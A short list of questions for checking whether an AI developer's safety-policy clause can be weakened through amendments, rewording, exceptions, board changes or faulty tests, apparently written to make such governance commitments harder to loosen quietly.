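- What is the smallest number of people who could let a model past the most important red line, counting every route and not only amendment?
- How long before the change takes effect would an outsider learn of it?
- Does changing a footnote, a baseline or the reading of a test count as changing the rule?
- What happens to a duty if somebody rewrites "we will" as "developers should", or leaves it out of a new document?
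- For how many days in two years could exceptions suspend the same safeguard?
- Does the required majority survive a larger board, an empty seat or a new trustee?
- Can an ordinary vote repeal the clause, or change another document that it depends on?
- Can the company correct a faulty test within a week? If it can't, staff will probably start ignoring the rule.
- When would the company's last real loosening have taken effect under the clause, and who would have had to vote against it to stop it?
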